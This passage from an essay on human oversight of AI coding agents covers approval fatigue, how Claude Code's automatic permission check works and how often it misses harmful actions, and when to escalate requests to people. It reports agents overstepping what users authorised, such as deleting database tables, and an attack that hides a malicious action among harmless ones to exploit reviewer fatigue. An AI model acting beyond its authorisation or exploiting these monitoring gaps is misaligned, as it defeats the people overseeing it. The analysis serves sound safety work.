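People also miss rare things that stay in view. Untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which draws on work by Jeremy Wolfe and others. Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). The running example has a similar rate, with five harmful requests in every 1,000.

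How often people miss a target depends partly on how common it is compared with other kinds of target. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and for anything belonging to certain categories at the same time. They missed 23 percent of the category targets when both kinds were equally common, but 37.5 percent when category targets made up a fifth of the total. In the second case, they missed 5 percent of the particular objects. A supervisor who mostly finds unwanted file deletions might likewise overlook an unusual upload.

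Eye-tracking studies have found that searchers often never look directly at a rare target and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searchers were thinking about something else. Sixty people looked for the letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some participants and 50 percent for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task.

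People who searched for the rare T missed it more often, and mind wandering explained most of the difference. In several statistical comparisons, the target's rarity explained almost nothing more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some effect of its own, because the competing models fitted almost equally well and two decades of earlier research suggest that it does. They also suspect that their questions kept drawing people's attention back to the task, and that mind wandering would be worse without them.

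Wolfe's group tested seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. A compulsory pause before the "approve" button becomes active may therefore achieve little, since the supervisor can spend the pause thinking about something else.

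### When most alarms are false

A permission prompt works like an alarm that sounds for every action. In the running example, 199 out of 200 alarms are false.

Even a fairly accurate, more selective alarm would still be wrong most of the time, mainly because harmful requests are rare. Suppose an automatic check flags 90 percent of harmful requests and only 5 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about two harmful requests and 24 harmless ones a day, so roughly 11 out of 12 alarms would be false.

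People carry their response to one warning over to others. Vance and colleagues review a 2012 experiment in which 81 percent of participants ignored a warning about a download. More than half of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. In another experiment they review, people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk was different.

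Clinicians who receive too many computer alerts develop alert fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest borrowing a measure from medical research on this problem and tracking whether a supervisor disagrees with an agent less over time. However, disagreement may also fall because the agent has improved.

Ignoring alarms can also be a reasonable response to experience. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that people in long experiments may become stricter about what they report as a signal because they have learned how rarely one occurs. A supervisor who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time, and a wrong approval may not cause visible damage until much later.

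### Trusting the agent

Habituation and rarity affect how closely people look at a request. People also tend to give too much weight to the machine's judgment, and this automation bias affects what they conclude. A related problem is complacency, where people check a system less because it has usually worked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that people also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Developers who supervise agents while writing code are in this situation all day.

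The same survey cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. These assumptions save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

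People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval prompts encourage this anchoring because they always show the agent's proposal first. Changing the prompt's design helped against habituation, but it gives people no new reason to doubt the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users sometimes record their own view before they see the agent's. This would be impractical for 480 requests a day but might suit a few serious ones.

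### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

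Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The announcement gives the number that only one side stopped, from which the rest follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

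Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, so adding a human to the check raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers added little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, and a second reviewer adds little if they struggle with the same cases as the first.

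Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The supervisor in the running example would reach 50 prompts within the first hour. At a catch rate of 5 percent, that person would approve 19 of every 20 harmful actions and stop one about every eight working days.

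Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading gets through prompts faster and may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Vance and colleagues also found a decline when they followed the same people for three weeks, so differences between testers probably don't explain all of it. The experiment with testers can't show how much of the decline came from habituation and how much from the rarity of dangerous commands.

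The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so the two catch rates are harder to compare. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making the check the default.

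Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about attacks on AI agents, accepted that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. A model graded the severity. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

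### Plans and permissions

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. They are not necessarily careless, because even a perfect supervisor in the running example would approve 99.5 percent.

Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a person may reject a harmless plan to get a better one, but they do show that the same users are willing to say no.

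A plan is also something people know how to judge. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 65 percent said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command. The developers knew what they wanted, so they could recognise a misunderstanding more easily than the danger in a line of shell code.

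Many approval prompts do not give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a Python setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

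Some developers avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so in practice they allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

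Of the 203 developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who reviewed code carefully were almost as likely to approve actions this way as the rest (61 against 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers aware of a security or privacy problem were more likely to do so than those who reported none (70 against 43 percent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both awareness and approvals.

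Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line views of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. The survey relied on self-reports, and careful people may be more likely to do both. Still, the finding is consistent with the higher rejection rate for plans.

Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, a toolmaker that gives an agent more freedom because of a long run of approvals could be responding to the user's exhaustion.

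### Mental fatigue among people who supervise AI

A person can have approval fatigue without feeling tired, but many people who supervise AI do report tiredness. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers for Boston Consulting Group. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Of the AI users, 14 percent said they had experienced it (Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026)). The people most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents.

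Workers who had to oversee AI closely reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Some also said they made more small mistakes. These are self-reports from a single survey, and jobs that need more oversight may be more tiring for other reasons. ITPro reports that "brain fry" was more common in marketing (26 percent) than in software development (18 percent), so supervising coding agents is not the only cause.

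In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83 percent of the developers surveyed said agents reduced their workload, 63 percent rated at least five out of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and half said both. The greatest demands came from understanding code they had not written, tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, and not knowing whether the output was correct.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

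Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that the design of current agents makes this decline in attention worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while also judging a fast stream of actions, plans and explanations, and soon begins to approve by habit. The user also gets less practice at the work itself. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

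Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Companies often judge and train agents partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval even more likely. The loop depends on developers treating approval as evidence that an action was right, which they could avoid by checking approvals against an independent measure.

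The evidence that supervising agents erodes people's skills is also weaker than the evidence that attention declines. Much of it comes from older forms of automation, from people's own accounts, or from early studies of other uses of AI, such as one that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users of a search engine evaluate the results it returns, whereas users of an agent authorise actions while a long plan is under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out some adaptation.

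To protect the supervisor's attention, Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask for approval less often and present a finished unit of work as one diff. Machines would check whatever needs no human judgment. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers would also stop rewarding sheer output and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approving. Planted errors could reveal when a reviewer's attention has lapsed, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

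Breaks have the best experimental support among these proposals, going back to Mackworth. Reviewing work in larger units is consistent with the evidence on plans and diffs, although more than half of the surveyed developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a second human review for consequential actions and training people to notice when their attention flags. The experiments give less support to these two proposals, because pairs of searchers also missed rare targets and Mackworth found that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so users may not welcome these changes.

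## Choosing which requests reach the supervisor

Showing a supervisor fewer harmless requests leaves more attention for the rest, but someone has to decide which requests to leave out. Escalation means sending a decision to a person instead of letting the agent or an automatic check settle it. A simple comparison of the drawbacks of escalating and not escalating shows when escalation is worthwhile, although the numbers used are often uncertain.

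### When a request is worth a person's attention

A review prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the supervisor notices. The expected benefit is therefore the chance of harm (p), times the loss the action would cause (L), times the supervisor's catch rate (c). A request is worth escalating if:

p × L × c > cost of attention and delay

Suppose each harmful action in the running example would cause a loss of $2,000. A 40-second review uses $1 of the supervisor's time, at $90 an hour, and holds up work worth another $1. The supervisor should then see a request only if its chance of harm is above 2/(2,000 × c):

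| Supervisor's catch rate | Escalate if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% |
| 17% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 2.0% |

The two lower catch rates are those of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

The average request in the running example has a 0.5 percent chance of being harmful, which justifies a review by a supervisor who catches every harmful request but not by one who catches 17 percent of them. Reviewing all 480 requests costs $960 a day. The reviews prevent $4,800 of harm a day if the supervisor catches everything, $816 at a catch rate of 17 percent and $240 at 5 percent.

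Under this rule, a less attentive supervisor should see fewer requests, because having them review the rest costs more than the losses it prevents. The requests they don't see may still be unsafe. The money may be better spent on raising the catch rate or limiting the damage the agents can do.

An automatic check can help because some requests are much more likely to be harmful than others. The check imagined earlier would flag about 26 requests a day, one in 12 of them harmful. Reviewing all 26 costs $52 and prevents $734 of harm, even if the supervisor catches only 17 percent of the harmful ones. Each of the other 454 requests has about a 0.05 percent chance of being harmful, which is too low to justify a review even by a supervisor who catches every harmful request.

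The system could also block flagged requests without asking anyone. Suppose wrongly blocking a harmless action costs $5, because the agent has to find another way. The expected cost of a flagged request is then $166 if the system allows it, about $140 if it goes to a supervisor who catches 17 percent, and less than $5 if the system blocks it. Asking the supervisor is better only when a wrongful block costs more than about $150. A person's judgment is therefore most valuable when refusing could also do serious harm, as with a missile crew's veto or an urgent repair to a live service.

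### When more review makes a system less safe

The catch rate in the rule is not fixed, because it can fall as the supervisor sees more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled two thirds of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer. The reviewer's catch rate after ℓ reviews was:

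r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20 percent. The table gives the results for three capacities.

| Capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best setting | Dangerous actions that pass at the best setting | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
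|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the system escalates some requests but not all of them. Dangerous actions go ahead without review if it escalates too few, and the reviewer becomes too tired to stop them if it escalates too many.

Turan acknowledges that this peak follows from the assumed fatigue function and is not a finding about real people. The assumed catch rates are also much higher than the measured ones. After 50 reviews, a simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 still catches half of dangerous actions, compared with about 5 percent for Anthropic's testers. Even when exhausted, the simulated reviewer catches a slightly larger share than the testers did early in their sessions. The relative decline is more realistic, since the testers' catch rate fell by more than two thirds and the simulated reviewer's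 falls by four fifths.

At the measured rates, the number of harmful actions stopped can also peak when the supervisor reviews only some of the requests. Suppose the supervisor in the running example catches 17 percent of harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5 percent after that. Reviewing all 480 requests would stop 0.15 harmful actions a day, while reviewing the 26 flagged ones would stop 0.37. If the system picked 26 requests at random, the supervisor would stop only 0.02 a day. Escalating fewer requests improves safety only if the check is good at identifying which ones to skip.

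Turan's scoring model separated dangerous actions from harmless ones poorly. To avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the harmless ones too. The correct scores are also unclear. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, it labelled 87 safe in the most permissive role and 45 in the most cautious.

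An attacker could exploit the supervisor's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated 26 percent resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### How Claude Code's automatic check works

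Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used filter of this kind. It has spread since August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. When the agent proposes an action, auto mode handles it in this order:

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with actions that the user has always allowed. It ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code.
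2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a fast check. This is a language model that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the fast check objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
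5. If the second check also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After repeated blocks, the decision goes to the user, or the program stops if no user is present.

Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checks to approve an action. Leaving out tool output protects the checks from malicious instructions in files and web pages, but it also means they cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

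In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial examples) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. At these rates, the fast check alone would wrongly block about 41 requests a day in the running example, and both checks together would wrongly block about two. But with both checks, a harmful action would get through every two and a half days, instead of every six with the fast check alone.

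The 17 percent miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the checks missed. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. All the real actions came from Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from other people's.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" might not mean that the agent can overwrite the history of a shared branch.

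Anthropic has since strengthened the check by giving it more information about the code repository. Its miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 percent on artificial attacks run by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result may not carry over to honest misunderstandings.

### Instructions that leave limits unstated

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests with clear goals but unclear limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets on a server that also ran other people's jobs. An answer key specified what the agent was allowed to act on in each case.

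Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded those limits, compared with 17 percent in Anthropic's data. It also blocked 20 percent of permitted actions. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent without it.

Much of the gap between the two rates comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they consider the two rates neither contradictory nor directly comparable.

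The exemption for file edits also explains a part of the gap, but only a small one. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits that neither check examined. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, and when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the record instead. Among the 160 actions that reached the checks, the miss rate was still 70 percent.

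A follow-up study suggests that the main reason is missing information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three products' checks approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond the limits. But 132 of those 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user had not mentioned this limit.

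Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, and where. They submitted the same actions to the same checks again:

| | Forbidden actions missed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the original runs because the checks do not always give the same answer twice.

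Neither using a more capable model nor giving the check more information about the files or jobs reliably helped. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the check also has the rule that colleagues' files are off limits. When the request included the rule, adding the tool output cut misses from 9 to 2 percent across the models that Yang and colleagues compared.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. This is probably the best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, and a real user may forget a rule or get one wrong.

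Some errors remained even when the rule was clear. Codex's check rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. The escalation rule could lead to the same mistake because it weighs only the expected loss, and a user may want the agent to leave a colleague's files alone no matter how little they are worth.

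### When other requests are waiting

The $2 cost of escalating a request is realistic only while the queue is short. When requests arrive at random, as in the earlier queue formula, each additional one holds up work for a total of 40/(1 − utilisation)² seconds, including its own wait and review. If every hour of held-up work costs $10, the threshold rises quickly as the supervisor takes on more agents:

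| Agents | Total delay caused by one more request | Cost of escalating it | Escalate if the chance of harm is above (catch rate 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | $2.00 | 0.59% |
| 12 | 17 minutes | $3.78 | 1.1% |
| 14 | 2 hours 30 minutes | $26.00 | 7.6% |

With 14 agents, nearly all of the cost comes from delaying other requests rather than from the supervisor's time. If the supervisor received only the 26 flagged requests a day, each would delay the others by a total of just 43 seconds.

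In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) added this kind of queue to the study of when software should defer to people. Their example was social media. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes reviewers' time. It ignores how widely posts of the same type can vary, and it takes no account of how busy the reviewers are. Their rule sends a post for review if:

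β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if the software decides alone, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will see the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β sets the weight of the loss relative to the delay. If the left-hand side is six for a post, the system sends it for review when five similar posts are waiting but not when seven are.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can either answer a question or pass it to a busy expert. They proved that, under their assumptions, the best policy is to pass a question on only when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined loss from the review and the future delay it causes. As the queue grows, the expert therefore receives only questions on which the model is less reliable.

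To apply this policy, the system must know how reliable the model is, and the model's confidence can be misleading. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by asking for 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On a set of medical questions, even when all 20 agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller 68 percent. Treating the share of answers that agreed as the model's accuracy on these questions led to at least 20 times as much avoidable loss as their best method, which learned the true accuracy from the experts' answers.

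Their experts never make mistakes, but people approving commands often do. When a supervisor catches only some errors, the benefit of escalating has to be multiplied by the catch rate, as in the simpler rule.

During the San Francisco power cut, a rule like this would have made Waymo's cars send fewer confirmation requests as the backlog grew. The cars would have crossed without confirmation at the dark junctions where their confidence was highest. Whether that would have been safe depends on how often the cars were wrong when their confidence was high.

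### How often to check a long task

A supervisor who approves a long task must also decide when to check its progress. Checking only at the end can mean redoing a lot of work, while checking after every step may be no quicker than doing the task by hand.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. The participants usually checked the result, then searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

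The researchers modelled this sequence using the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check a result, inspect a step and redo a step. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

Suppose a task has ten steps of ten seconds each, a check also takes ten seconds, and the agent makes a mistake at step 3. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo eight steps. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only three, so the ten-second check saves 50 seconds of work. If the mistake is at step 9 instead, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only shortens the search for the mistake.

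Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people supervising a simulated agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With the recommended checkpoints, the average time per task fell from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5 percent), and 81 percent of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the total time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late.

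The experiment may slightly overstate the savings. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, whereas the success rates used in the model imply that about two thirds would. On a task without mistakes, the extra checks only add time.

The number of checks should fall as agents improve. According to the model, a supervisor should check a 16-step task after nearly every step if the agent gets 70 percent of steps right or fewer. If the agent gets 99 percent right, one check at the end is enough.

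That advice is reasonable only when a mistake wastes time but does no other harm. If step 4 deletes a live database, a check at the end is too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before such steps, regardless of the agent's accuracy. The model also depends on people noticing mistakes when they check, but participants in the eight-person study missed the mistake in one in five of 40 trials.

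### Reviewing requests in batches

A checkpoint that covers several steps is a form of batching. It reduces interruptions and can save time, because the supervisor has to recall what an agent is doing only once. But a batch can be too large. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each check took 38 percent less time with intermediate checkpoints than at the end, because there were fewer steps to consider.

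Suppose the supervisor in the running example spends 25 of the 40 seconds recalling the agent's task and 15 judging the action. Reviewing five requests from the same agent together would then take 100 seconds instead of 200. If the supervisor handled all requests this way, utilisation would fall from 67 to 33 percent.

But each agent sends a request only every ten minutes, so the first request in a batch of five would wait 40 minutes for the last. This is acceptable if the agent can keep working on a separate copy of the code and none of its changes take effect until the supervisor approves them. An agent that has to stop after each request would never complete a batch.

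Requests from different agents can also be batched if they share a cause. If a broken server leads ten agents to ask whether they may switch to a backup, the supervisor can answer all ten at once in 40 seconds, instead of spending nearly seven minutes answering them separately. A wrong answer would then affect all ten agents, so it may be worth spending longer on it.

The supervisor can also approve or reject the agent's plan before work begins. Users reject plans more readily than single requests. A sentence stating whose files the agent may change covers every later action in the task, and in tests by Yang and colleagues it prevented all forbidden proposals. For routine work with clear boundaries, this is probably a better use of a minute than approving one or two more commands.

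### What a filter can hide

One objection to filtering is that the supervisor never sees requests the filter wrongly allows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had asked for. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. Neither effect was apparent from the command's name.

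A supervisor looking at the same command would probably have approved it too. The remedy tested in the study was to run the command in an isolated copy of the system first and report what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough evidence to block the command. Reports were typically under one kilobyte, and the automatic approver using them decided in about three seconds. People could use such reports too, since a shrinking database is easier to judge in 40 seconds than the contents of a compiled program.

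Filtering also removes evidence of the filter's own errors. In the models of Lykouris and Weng and of Saketos and colleagues, the system gets feedback on a decision only if a person reviews it. A system that becomes confident too early may stop sending a certain kind of case for review, and so never get the feedback that would correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model is less reliable than it looks until enough reviews show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng reserve some reviews for types of post that the software cannot yet classify, and allow no more than one such post to wait at a time.

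Reviewing a random sample of the allowed requests is a simpler safeguard, but it would find few harmful ones in the running example. A supervisor who reviewed ten unflagged requests a day would see a harmful one about every 190 working days and, at a catch rate of 17 percent, recognise one roughly every four and a half years. Reviews should find more harmful requests if they concentrate on unfamiliar actions or on those the check nearly blocked.

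Removing the filter would not solve the problem either, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. But the testers had no particular knowledge of the systems involved. Supervisors who know which files belong to a colleague have information that no check can use until they write it down. The objection is therefore more convincing for unclear permissions than for obviously destructive commands. Yang and colleagues recommend that systems ask the user when the limits are uncertain, but they did not measure how many questions this would add.

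A large possible loss is another reason to send a request to a person, even if the filter finds nothing wrong. If an action could cause $200,000 of damage instead of $2,000, a supervisor who catches only 5 percent of harmful actions should review it whenever the chance of harm is above 0.02 percent. Unflagged requests in the running example have about a 0.05 percent chance of causing harm, so every action with that much at stake should go to the supervisor.

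## Judging a single request quickly and well

The supervisor in the running example has about 40 seconds for each request. Laboratory experiments on simple choices have measured how much accuracy people lose by deciding faster, and studies of firefighters and naval officers describe how experienced people limit that loss.

### Speed and accuracy

Psychologists often model a quick decision as gathering evidence. Each piece is unreliable, so the person adds pieces up until the total favouring one answer reaches a set level, called the bound. A lower bound makes decisions faster but less accurate, which is known as the speed-accuracy trade-off.

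Suppose the supervisor checks a request one clue at a time, looking at the folder it affects, then the agent's task, and so on. Each clue takes four seconds and points to the right verdict 70 percent of the time. The supervisor decides once one verdict is ahead by a chosen number of clues:

| Lead required | Average time | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clue | 4 s | 70% |
| 2 clues | 14 s | 84% |
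| 3 clues | 26 s | 93% |
| 4 clues | 37 s | 97% |

Going from 26 to 37 seconds adds only four percentage points, but it cuts the number of mistakes by more than half.

These figures assume that both verdicts are equally likely at the start. If only one request in 200 is harmful, there must be seven more clues pointing to harm than pointing away from it before the request is probably harmful. A supervisor who waits for that much evidence will approve almost everything. A harmful action often does far more damage than a needless refusal, so it can be right to refuse a request that is probably harmless.

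### Deciding before a deadline

Suppose the supervisor has 20 seconds to veto an action, enough for five clues, and wants one verdict to lead by three. In 40 percent of cases, time will run out before either verdict has that lead. If the supervisor accepts a lead of one at the fifth clue, every request gets a verdict and 84 percent of the verdicts are correct. A deadline therefore justifies lowering the required lead as time passes, but the verdicts that depend on the lower requirement are correct only 70 percent of the time.

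The supervisor could instead refuse whenever time runs out before either choice has a clear lead. This would stop 96 percent of harmful actions, up from 84 percent, but also 44 percent of harmless ones, up from 16 percent. Refusing is the better choice if the agent can easily try again.

People do lower their bound as a deadline approaches. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, asked 21 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. With no deadline, participants typically took 1.19 seconds and were right 86.8 percent of the time. With a deadline of 1.4 seconds and a heavy penalty for missing it, they took 0.70 seconds and were right 77.8 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that answers given right at the deadline were no better than guesses.

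The participants also hurried more than they needed to. They lowered the bound gradually, but the best strategy was to keep it steady for a while and lower it steeply near the end. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that the bound should start to fall earlier if people are unsure when the deadline will come. Knowing exactly how much time is left should therefore let a supervisor gather evidence for longer.

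*Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* points out that slow answers can be less accurate even if the bound never moves, because people take longer when the evidence is weak. Murphy and colleagues found that a model with a fixed bound fitted their results considerably worse. Whether or not the bound moves, a supervisor who is still hesitating as time runs out has reason to distrust the decision they reach.

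### Recognising a familiar situation

Judging moving dots requires no background knowledge, but people with experience of a task can often recognise a situation before going through the clues one by one. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. The commanders made 132 of these decisions in under a minute.

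Klein and colleagues had expected the commanders to compare at least two options, but the commanders did so in only 18 cases. In 127 cases, they recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it. The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commander thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out. The commander acts if it seems likely to work, and otherwise adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible action.

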